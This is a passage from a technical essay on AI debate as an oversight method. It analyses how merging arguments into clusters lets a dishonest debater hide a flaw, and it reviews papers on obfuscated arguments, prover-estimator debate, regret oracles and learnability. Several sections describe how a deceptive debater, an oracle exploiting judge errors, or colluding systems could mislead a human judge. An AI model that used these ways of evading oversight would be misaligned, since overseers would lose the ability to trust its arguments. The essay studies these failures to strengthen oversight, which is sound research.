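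Merging also changes Alice's incentives. Suppose she can score 0 by admitting that the patch is unsafe. In the full game, the false claim scores −1 for her, so she does better by admitting the fault. In the merged game, the false claim scores +0.2, so she does better by lying.

Splitting the cluster makes no difference until the winning objection is almost alone in its new cluster. If it shares a cluster with k − 1 losing objections, the cluster's average payoff is 2/k − 1.

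| Size of the winning objection's cluster | Its average payoff to Bob | What the solver has Bob say | How often the false claim wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.8 | Tests are missing | 60% |
| 5 | −0.6 | Tests are missing | 60% |
| 3 | −0.33 | Tests are missing | 60% |
| 2 | 0 | The length check is inadequate | 50% |
| 1 | +1 | The length check is inadequate | Never |

A designer who halved the cluster to test whether finer distinctions mattered would see no change in Bob's play and might conclude that a cluster of ten was acceptable.

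Other ways of valuing the cluster have problems too. If a language model writes the objection after Bob chooses the cluster, the average depends on how often the model writes each one. If it names 64 bytes once in a hundred attempts, the cluster is worth −0.98. If the designer stores one typical objection to represent the cluster, it will probably be a losing one. The designer could instead give the cluster the value of its best member, +1. Bob would then choose the right cluster, but the label doesn't specify which length to name, and if he picked one at random he would lose nine times in ten.

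### One flawed argument in a hundred

Merging the arguments Bob hears can do as much damage as merging the arguments he makes. Suppose Alice supports her answer with an argument from a cluster of 100, 99 sound and one flawed. Only the flawed argument supports a false answer. Bob can let the argument stand, which scores 0, or challenge it, which scores +1 if it is flawed and −1 if it is sound.

If Bob hears Alice's actual words, he challenges only the flawed argument. If he sees only the cluster's label and treats all 100 arguments as equally likely, he expects 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98 from a challenge, so he never makes one. A dishonest Alice can then use the flawed argument every time.

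A better solver would account for the fact that Alice chooses the argument. Suppose Bob thinks she is dishonest, and so will use the flawed argument, with probability p. A challenge is then worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to him. If p is 0.3, he expects −0.4 and still never challenges, so every false answer stands. If p is 0.6, he expects +0.2 and challenges everything, including every sound argument from an honest Alice. The better solver corrects Bob's estimate of how likely the argument is to be flawed, but he still can't tell which argument he is facing, because merging removed the words that distinguish them.

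### Cards come from the deck, arguments from an opponent

A poker bucket with the same proportions would do little harm. Suppose one play is best for 99 of its hands and another is best for the last. Chance deals the exceptional hand about once in a hundred times, so playing it wrongly loses little on average. If chance also chose Alice's argument, Bob would miss a gain of 1 in one debate out of a hundred by never challenging, or 0.01 per debate. When a dishonest Alice chooses the argument, he misses that gain every time, so the same merger loses him a hundred times as much.

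The average of the members' values is the right value for a cluster only if chance picks the member. If Bob picks the member, the cluster is worth as much to him as its best member, provided he can find it. If Alice picks, he should expect the member worst for him.

Poker players have some influence over what a bucket contains. If a player bets only with her strongest hands, those hands become more likely once she has bet, and CFR takes this into account. But she can't hold the exceptional hand more often than she is dealt it, whereas a debater can repeat a flawed argument in every debate. Kroer and Sandholm's error bound gives less weight to payoff errors that chance rarely produces, but an error that an opponent can produce at will would need full weight.

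### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even without merging, a critic can be unable to locate a flaw. An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into steps so that neither debater can feasibly find the faulty step, even if both know it exists. If the rules require the critic to point to the flaw, a dishonest debater can use such an argument to avoid losing.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from number theory. Alice claims that a number x is prime, although it is the product of two very large primes. She divides the numbers below x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a fast test that x has factors, but no one knows a fast way to find them. Whichever interval Bob picks, Alice divides it again and repeats her claim. If he picks at random among ten intervals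 in each of five rounds, he reaches a false claim about once in 100,000 debates.

In prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, Alice splits her claim into q subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge. If Alice is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to Bob's error.

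Suppose one of the q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob says each has a 1/q chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and it will almost certainly be true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q. She therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that she can't find either.

The drawback is that Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument. If a conclusion needs every one of many subclaims, he can cast doubt on it by lowering each probability slightly, and Alice will find no large error to point to. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires her argument to be stable. Suppose that each subclaim gets a wrong answer with probability at most ε, with the errors related to one another in any way at all. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects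 an earlier definition, which had caused an error in the main theorem.)

An argument that needs all q of its subclaims has ρ = q, because a single error in a random place always reverses the conclusion but makes any given subclaim wrong with probability only 1/q. An argument from many studies can be much more stable. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, the majority changes only when errors affect a quarter of those favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

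The main theorem guarantees that in a debate of d rounds, an honest Alice who has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so if Bob misstates his probabilities, his loss when he is caught exceeds his earlier gains. For any strategy Alice might use, some Bob can also limit her average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Wrong answers therefore lower her payoff against this Bob, even when nobody can say where her argument goes wrong. He needs only moderately more computation than Alice as long as q, the number of subclaims, is small. The bound on his computation grows with 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

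If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. Buhl and colleagues describe this outcome as no answer, which makes the method less useful but doesn't lead it to accept a false claim. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' code-review example, Alice avoids the problem by providing enough tests that Bob's doubts about any single one don't matter.

### How much rests on one claim

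*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in computer science. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing every answer would reverse the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that can be divided among the subclaims so that the weights in every sensitive block sum to at least 1.

Suppose Alice says that most of 99 papers support her, and claims 66 of them. A critic must discredit at least 17 of the 66 to overturn the majority, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she claims only 50, discrediting one paper is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and the sum is 50.

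In the new protocol, Bob first checks that the sum of the weights is within an agreed limit, and Alice loses if it isn't. He then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims form a sensitive block, so they hold a weight of at least 1 out of ρ. Bob therefore picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ, without knowing which ones are false. Over d levels he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at each, that is at least one debate in 64. If she instead had 99 subclaims at each level and needed all of them, the probability could be as low as one in 970,299.

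The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgment as a black box. If every step has sensitivity at least ρ, a checker that gets m human judgments can distinguish a true conclusion from some false alternative with an advantage of at most m/ρ^d.

### Consequences for merging

Neither paper considers merging utterances, so I am inferring how their results apply to it. When Alice claims that the length check is adequate, she implies that all ten objections fail. That claim has a sensitivity of 10, because any one successful objection overturns it. A cluster's average alone doesn't show this sensitivity. If Bob can't tell the objections apart and picks one at random, he catches her once in ten debates. For the cluster of 100 arguments, a random check finds the flaw once in a hundred.

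Grouping claims under broader headings doesn't avoid the lower bound either. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold, has a sensitivity of 100. Dividing it into ten groups of ten gives a sensitivity of 10 at each of two levels, and 10 × 10 is still 100. The bound assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. If they are the same question in different words, one judgment settles them all, so merging them saves work and loses nothing. Merging claims that are merely similar doesn't reduce the number of necessary checks.

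Merging should do the least harm when a conclusion depends on many pieces of evidence and no small number of them can overturn it, as with the 66 papers. A designer could use sensitivity to decide where merging is acceptable. Even there, Bob has to examine an actual paper, because he can't catch a mistake from the label "supporting studies". And if the protocol limits sensitivity to 4, it will reject Alice's claim that all ten length objections fail, whether or not the patch is safe. The protocols with guarantees therefore exclude the arguments in which a merged cluster is most likely to hide something decisive.

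A judge has much less to check when a critic can name the exact fault. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. For a computation of about a million logical steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits: 20 to find the step Bob means and three to check it. The result assumes debaters of unlimited ability, who can always find the faulty step. If Bob could only name a cluster of a thousand steps, the judge might have to check all of them.

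### Merging only one side

A designer could merge only one player's moves, as Waugh and colleagues did in Leduc hold'em, which gives that player the least exploitable strategy his abstraction allows. But if the designer merges Bob's objections, his best available strategy in the patch debate is still to complain about missing tests, with an expected score of −0.2. Bob wins only if the designer leaves his objections separate.

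The debate is meant to find out which debater is honest, so we can't decide in advance to leave that debater's moves unmerged. If the patch were safe, Alice would be the honest one. Suppose Bob then made a misleading objection, and only one of her ten possible replies explained why it was wrong. Merging the ten replies would give them a value of −0.8 for her, and her true claim could lose.

The designer can solve the game twice, leaving a different side unmerged each time. In a zero-sum game, restricting a player can never raise the score he can guarantee himself. The run that merges Bob's moves therefore gives a lower limit on his true value, and the run that merges Alice's gives an upper limit. In the patch debate these limits are −0.2 and +1. The designer can infer from this wide gap that merging has hidden something important, but not who is right, because a hidden reply by Alice could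 produce a similar gap.

Both runs require many verdicts. Suppose a debate has six turns, three per side, with 1,000 utterances available at each turn, or ten clusters if they are merged. Merging both sides leaves a million possible endings, but merging only one side leaves a trillion (10^3 × 1,000^3), so two runs would need two trillion verdicts. If the unmerged side can use any text of 100 tokens, each run has about 10^1413 endings, so a solver would have to search for good utterances instead of listing them all.

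A designer who worries mainly about approving bad patches could do only the run that leaves the critic's objections unmerged. That run might reject a safe patch whose defence is hidden in a cluster, but it would not miss a winning objection. Re-solving during the debate would not help, because the 64-byte objection belongs to a familiar cluster and so would not seem unexpected.

### Clusters that may be "unknown"

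Researchers in formal verification, who try to prove that a program or circuit can never go wrong, have long merged states under a stricter rule. A merged cluster can do anything that at least one of its members can do, so the model includes everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If nothing goes wrong in the model, nothing can go wrong in the real system. If something does go wrong in the model, the tool checks whether the real system can produce the same sequence of events. If it can't, the tool splits the cluster that caused the false alarm and tries again, a procedure called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

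Games are harder, because a move that helps one player hurts the other. We can't prove that a player wins using a model that gives her too many options, or that she loses using one that gives her too few. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2004) introduced abstractions of turn-based games in which the answer can be yes, no or unknown. Earlier cautious abstractions could prove only that one particular player had a winning strategy. These abstractions preserve winning strategies for both players, so a yes or no in the abstract game also holds in the full one. *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone) extends three-valued abstraction to games in which players lack some information, as a debater does when he hears only a label.

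In the patch debate, this rule means that Alice's claim is safe from a cluster of objections only if every objection in the cluster fails. A program can test this by calculating with ranges of lengths. The check accepts inputs of 0 to 64 bytes, and the patch adds a zero byte, so it writes 1 to 65 bytes. The block holds only 64, so the program can't conclude that every accepted input fits. It marks the cluster "unknown" and splits it. For inputs of 0 to 63 bytes, the patch writes at most 64, so objections about them fail. The check rejects inputs longer than 64 bytes, so objections about those fail too. For an input of 64 bytes, the patch writes 65, so Bob's objection about that input succeeds.

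A few calculations have settled all ten objections and every length that nobody mentioned. The program initially allows the cluster any value from −1 to +1, instead of assigning it −0.8. Since +1 is better for Bob than −0.2, the solver can't rule out the cluster in favour of missing tests until it has examined the cluster's members. In the other example, Bob may accept the label only if all 100 arguments are sound. One is not, so he has to find out which argument Alice used.

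The patch suits this method because simple arithmetic can check a whole range of inputs at once. No similar calculation shows that every wording of an objection to, say, a research plan would fail. Testing samples is much weaker, because an opponent needs only one objection that succeeds. If 300 randomly chosen objections from a cluster all fail, a designer can be about 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of its members would succeed. In most natural-language debates, nearly every cluster would probably remain "unknown", and the program would keep splitting clusters until the abstract game was close to the full game.

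An "unknown" is still better than an average that wrongly looks like an answer, because an overseer can withhold approval until someone has examined the cluster. The method may also be practical for the parts of a debate that concern code or mathematics. In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that debaters supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the debate protocol for less precise ones.

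### Merging arguments in a graph

*Existential Abstraction on Argumentation Frameworks via Clustering* (Saribatur and Wallner, 2021) applies the verification approach to arguments. It starts from a graph of which arguments attack which others. A set of arguments is admissible if its members don't attack one another and, whenever an argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. Real graphs can contain too many arguments for a person to follow, so Saribatur and Wallner merge some of them into clusters. A cluster attacks an argument if at least one of its members does.

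In one of Saribatur and Wallner's graphs, argument c attacks d, and d attacks e. Since d doesn't attack c, it can't be admissible by itself. But if c and e are merged into one cluster (with two other arguments), d's attack on e counts as an attack on the whole cluster, so d appears to defend itself against c. They call such a result spurious. A debate program that made this mistake would credit a debater with refuting a whole cluster of objections after refuting only one of them.

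Merging causes the same error in the patch debate. In the full graph, ten objections attack Alice's claim, and her replies attack nine of them. If a program merges the objections into one cluster and the replies into another, the reply cluster attacks the objection cluster, and her claim looks well defended. This result is spurious because nothing answers the objection about 64 bytes. If the program splits that objection from its cluster, the merged graph contains an unanswered attack on the claim, and the claim no longer belongs to any admissible set.

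Saribatur and Wallner prove that merging never loses an admissible set, so any argument ruled out in the merged graph is also indefensible in the original. In one example, they merge five of eight arguments and can still show that c is indefensible, because only d could defend it and c and d conflict. Acceptance in the merged graph, however, may be spurious. Under the rules for admissible sets, the method can rule out only an argument that has a cluster to itself, because a larger cluster might always contain a defensible argument.

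A designer can't approve mergers one at a time, either. In another example, merging a with a′ causes no errors, and neither does also merging b with b′ in a separate cluster. Argument b attacks c, and nothing answers b, so c is indefensible. But when all four share a cluster, a's attack on a′ looks like an answer to b, and c seems to have a defence.

Checking whether a result is spurious is coNP-complete, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Saribatur and Wallner use a tool that can start with a single cluster and split it whenever a spurious result appears. They intend the merged graphs mainly as explanations for people, and the tool can check them against the original graph. A debate program could split off the objection about 64 bytes only if someone had already thought of it.

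## Debate with a best-response oracle instead of a smaller tree

A designer could also leave the debate at full size and rely on a system that finds good replies in it. In a short talk, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) said a debate might have 2^1000 strategies. He added that many of the sentences may mean the same thing, but that the game is still exponentially large even so. He said none of the algorithms in his own book on the subject would work, because their running time grows with the size of the game. He suggested using the AI system itself, which can look at how an opponent has been playing and propose a strong response.

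### Regret without a list of moves

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a game that two players repeat for T rounds. In each round, both players choose one of N actions at the same time, and a fixed table gives payoffs between 0 and 1. An action is a whole sentence, so N is enormous.

As with CFR, the players approach an equilibrium of a zero-sum game by reducing their average regret, measured here against the best single action in hindsight. They can't read the whole table, but they can call an oracle that takes the opponent's past moves and returns the action that would have earned the most against them. In the theory, each call takes one unit of time, however large N is.

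Hazan and Koren (2015) proved in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* that even with an oracle that returns the exact best response, approximating the value of such a game takes total computing time of order √N in the worst case. (Chen and colleagues describe this as a lower bound on regret, but it is a bound on computing time.) Without the oracle, the time is of order N, so for a debate the oracle reduces 2^1000 steps to 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150. Merging paraphrases until only 2^500 sentences remained would reduce the time with the oracle to 2^250 steps, which is still impossible.

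Exact best responses cause part of the trouble because they are predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player always chooses the move that would have done best against the opponent's past moves. An opponent who knows this can work out each move in advance and beat it. The player needs to vary his moves, but the oracle returns only one at a time. But Hazan and Koren's lower bound applies even to players who randomize.

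Chen and colleagues therefore put the randomness inside the oracle, which adds a random number to each action's total before picking the highest. Suppose three objections would have won 40, 39 and 12 of the past 60 debates. An exact oracle always returns the first, but with a suitable amount of noise it returns the second nearly as often as the first, and the third rarely. This rule is an older method called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader. A player who follows it calls the oracle once per round and has total regret of order √(T ln N).

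Ignoring constants, the average regret is then √(ln N / T). For N = 2^1000 sentences, ln N is about 693, so it takes about 69,000 rounds to bring the average regret down to 0.1. Merging paraphrases into 2^500 clusters would put about 3 × 10^150 sentences in each cluster, on average, but would only halve the number of rounds. On this measure, Hazan is right that duplicates hardly matter. Only a drastic merger makes a large difference, such as one that leaves ten clusters and reduces the number of rounds to about 230.

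Chen and colleagues' main new algorithm also controls a second kind of regret, which matters when the players' interests are not strictly opposed. It makes about T × ln(T/δ) oracle calls in each round, where T is the number of rounds and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 69,000 rounds and δ at 1%, that is over a million calls per round. Hazan said in his talk that the algorithm was not yet practical. Debate is zero-sum, so the simpler method is sufficient.

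### When one debater answers the other

This model fits a debate in which each side writes one statement without seeing the other's, but debaters normally reply to each other. The payoff table can represent replies only if each of the second speaker's actions is a plan that specifies an answer to everything the first speaker might say. If the first speaker has two possible utterances and the second has two possible answers to each, the second speaker has 2 × 2 = 4 plans. With m utterances and m answers to each, there are m^m plans.

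The logarithm of m^m is m × ln m, so the bound now grows with the number of utterances itself, which increases exponentially with sentence length. Chen and colleagues do not make this calculation. The table gives the number of rounds needed for an average regret of 0.1, again ignoring constants.

| Possible utterances | Both speak at once | The second speaker answers the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 230 | 2,300 |
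| 1,000 | 690 | 690,000 |
| 2^500 | 35,000 | 10^155 |
| 2^1000 | 69,000 | 7 × 10^305 |

Merging therefore becomes valuable again when one side can reply. Going from 1,000 utterances to ten clusters then divides the number of rounds by 300, compared with three when both sides speak at once, because the second speaker has to learn a separate answer to each utterance. A language model would probably do much better than the bound suggests, because learning a reply to one objection helps it answer similar ones. But it would then be relying on similarity between utterances, as a designer does when forming clusters.

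### A hidden group of good arguments

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) assumes that most utterances are useless. In its model, an unknown group of r actions earns more than any action outside the group, whatever the opponent does. The algorithm starts with one arbitrary action and repeatedly adds best responses, much like the policy-space response oracles that Gemp and colleagues used for negotiation. Every action it adds belongs to the hidden group, because no action outside the group can be a best response. A swap regret bound then depends on r instead of the total number of actions, N. Swap regret is a stricter measure of regret that lets the player, in hindsight, replace each action he used with a different one.

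The improvement helps in games that need this stricter measure, but it doesn't make a zero-sum debate faster to solve. The bound is of order √(T r³ ln r), so even with only ten good arguments (r = 10), reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 230,000 rounds, compared with about 69,000 under the ordinary regret bound for all 2^1000 sentences.

The assumption also fits irrelevant sentences better than subtle objections. A grammatical, relevant sentence may always beat gibberish, but the objection about an input of exactly 64 bytes wins against one faulty length check and loses against a correct one. It doesn't beat every move outside the hidden group whatever the opponent says, so it may not belong to the group. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be restrictive, and suggest allowing the good actions to depend on the opponent's move. They have not yet tested the algorithm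 on language models.

### Adding noise to real debates

Chen and colleagues tested the value of randomness in debates about QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on long passages. Two debaters could read the passage, and one argued for the correct answer while the other argued for the most tempting wrong one. The judge saw only their arguments and the text they quoted. The same model, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, played all three roles in December 2023 and January 2024. The researchers used 100 questions from the easy half of the set because the model had performed too poorly on the hard questions.

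A debate lasted up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either voted or asked for more. In the control debates, the models always chose the most probable next word. Chen and colleagues added randomness either by changing the probabilities shown to the debaters by a random amount, typically about 0.2, or by letting the debaters sample their words at random.

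With both kinds of noise together, the judge chose the correct answer more often than in the control debates. If the noise made no difference, a gain at least this large would have a 4.5% chance of occurring (one-tailed p = 0.045). If the judge's accuracy was about 50%, the gain would be roughly 12 percentage points. The judge was also significantly less likely to end a debate without choosing an answer.

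This is weak evidence. A two-tailed test, which allows for noise doing harm, would give a p-value of about 0.09. Chen and colleagues also compared three noisy settings with the control. If those comparisons were independent, at least one would reach 0.045 by chance about 13% of the time.

The experiment also differs greatly from the theory. The debaters chose words at random, whereas the theory has them search all possible replies for the one with the highest score after noise. They also played at most five rounds on each question, rather than one game tens of thousands of times. With five rounds and N = 2^1000, the formula gives an average regret of about 12, though the true figure can't exceed 1. The gain may come from randomness making the debaters repeat themselves less, which has nothing to do with equilibrium, and newer models might not show it at all.

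### What the oracle has to find

An oracle would handle the patch debate correctly. If Alice claims that the length check is adequate, the best response is the objection about 64 bytes, and an oracle returns it by definition. Nobody has to group similar objections, so averaging over a cluster can't hide the winning one.

But a best-response oracle must, by definition, always find the best reply, including the subtle objection that an overseer needs the debate to produce. Finding that objection is the hardest part of the problem. If a language model serves as the oracle and never generates the 64-byte case, the objection is missing from the game, just as if a designer had deleted it. Bob would again fall back on missing tests, and a program that compared his results only with the other objections the model had found would report no regret.

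Hazan said that the oracle can be approximate. An approximate oracle is good enough if it finds an objection slightly less persuasive than the best one, but missing the only successful objection is not a small error. No practical oracle exists for some arguments, such as the false claim about a prime number in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example.

Counting each oracle call as one unit of time also leaves out a lot of judging. The oracle looks for the reply that would have done best against everything the opponent has said so far. Late in a run of 69,000 rounds, testing one new candidate in full takes almost 69,000 verdicts. At one new candidate per round, the whole run takes about 2.4 billion verdicts. A program could test each candidate on a sample of the opponent's past statements, but it might then miss a rare statement that the candidate fails to answer.

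Even so, an imperfect oracle has an advantage over a fixed set of clusters. Suppose a model proposes the 64-byte objection in only 5% of its attempts. Sixty independent attempts would then have about a 95% chance of including it, and the judge could recognize it when it appeared. In the merged game, extra computation could not have helped Bob. Developers can also measure how well an oracle searches by planting known flaws and counting how many it finds, though this would not test for kinds of flaws they had not thought of.

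Like a solver, though, an oracle will exploit the judge's errors, so it will find persuasive but misleading arguments as readily as correct ones.

### Abstraction inside a neural network

In practice, the oracle would be a neural network, which can merge situations without anyone defining clusters. Deep CFR, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019 and Xu and colleagues used for Werewolf, is an early example. Its network is much smaller than the table of regrets it replaces, so it has to apply what it learns in one situation to many others. If it gives two situations the same output, it has in effect merged them, but the designer has no list of buckets to inspect.

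*Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) makes part of this merging explicit. Its method, LAMIR, learns a model of a game from complete records of play, then uses the model to look ahead without access to the rules. At every point in a game, the players share some public knowledge, and each player could be in any of many information sets consistent with it. LAMIR groups these sets into a fixed number of learned clusters. One network produces the clusters, another assigns each real information set to one of them, and a third predicts how play continues. CFR+ then solves the next step of the game, and a value estimate replaces everything beyond it.

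Kubíček and Lisý compared the exploitability of LAMIR and RNaD in small versions of Goofspiel, the card-bidding game Fujii used, and in Oshi-Zumo, another bidding game. RNaD is the learning method behind a Stratego program that reached the level of human experts. With enough clusters, LAMIR was less exploitable than an RNaD strategy trained at the same time. This held both when LAMIR grouped situations by legal moves alone and when it also used RNaD's strategy and past actions. When it grouped them by RNaD's strategy alone, it was more exploitable than RNaD in five-card Goofspiel.

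A few clusters were sometimes enough. A separate test grouped real information sets with k-means and solved the merged game with CFR. Using more than 10 clusters in five-card Goofspiel, or more than 20 in the six-card version, reduced exploitability only slightly further, although the largest groups of information sets to be merged contained 30 and 168 respectively. In Oshi-Zumo, five learned clusters could replace as many as 625 information sets without loss. But in five-card Goofspiel, LAMIR's exploitability stayed above zero even with a cluster for every information set, mainly because its network mispredicted payoffs.

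For large games, Kubíček and Lisý could compare the methods only by playing them against each other. They used 20 clusters in versions of Goofspiel where the public information could be consistent with more than 10^18 states.

| Cards per player | LAMIR's win rate, grouping by legal moves | LAMIR's win rate, grouping by RNaD's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| 13 | 60.7% | 58.3% |
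| 15 | 80.5% | 61.8% |

The best result, 80.5%, came from grouping by legal moves. Yet in the smaller games, this grouping left out information that an optimal abstraction would need. As in the poker tournaments, a strategy with a high win rate may still have serious weaknesses. Kubíček and Lisý say that trained networks playing without look-ahead are usually very exploitable. They cite Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, who trained adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs. Go, like a debate where both sides read the whole transcript, has no hidden information, so this weakness doesn't depend on it.

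LAMIR's clusters merge information sets, so they would not help with a standard debate, where nothing is hidden. Standard debate is difficult because there are so many possible utterances, and LAMIR does not reduce the number of actions. With 1,000 candidate utterances for each side, a single exchange has a million possibilities. A network that estimates who is winning could still treat two transcripts as the same, even if they differed in one decisive condition. A developer could look for such errors by changing one condition in an objection and checking whether the estimate and the reply change as they should.

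### Learning what the judge will accept

Chen et al. and Buzaglo et al. assume that the payoff table stays fixed and that the oracle can search it. In real training, each question is new, and the debaters have to learn what convinces the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) studies this problem. In its model, a Proposer answers a yes-or-no question and defends the answer, and a Responder argues against it. The debaters know only a set of possible judges that includes the real one. They hear the verdict after each debate but never learn the correct answer. Lechner et al. count the Proposer's wrong answers.

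One of their examples shows how a reasonable training objective can fail. The same question comes up in every round, and the Proposer can make one of two arguments. If it uses the sound argument, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the Responder says. If it uses the other, the judge accepts whichever answer the Responder supports. The Proposer doesn't know which argument is sound or which answer is correct, so it picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until it loses.

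Suppose the Responder is trained to minimize its worst-case losses. A Proposer with the correct answer and the sound argument beats every Responder strategy in every round, so all strategies have the same worst case, and always agreeing with the Proposer counts as optimal. With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. The Responder agrees, the judge accepts the answer, and neither player ever changes its strategy. The expected number of wrong answers over T rounds is therefore at least T/4.

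The result is much better if the Responder minimizes its regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. It then has to object whenever an objection would succeed, and the Proposer gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average over the whole run. Lechner and colleagues prove more generally that the number of wrong answers never exceeds the sum of the two debaters' regrets. Buhl and colleagues worried that a model might never try certain strong counterarguments in training. This example shows that the same failure can occur when every counterargument is available and easy to find.

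Low regret may be hard to achieve. In another example, opposed debaters that each minimize their worst-case regret can give wrong answers in half the rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating models. But the cooperating debaters in their theory share the goal of finding the correct answer. The debate proposal sets two systems against each other partly because developers can't assume the systems have this goal. Two systems that cooperated for some other purpose could mislead the judge together.

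These results concern the number of mistakes, not the computation needed to choose a good argument, so they don't provide the missing oracle. They do show that a judge's errors can multiply the debaters' mistakes. For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of k × d if the judge errs in k rounds. If d is 10 and the judge errs 100 times, the debaters could make about 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, 100 wrong labels would cause little more than 100 extra mistakes if the run was long and the problem simple.
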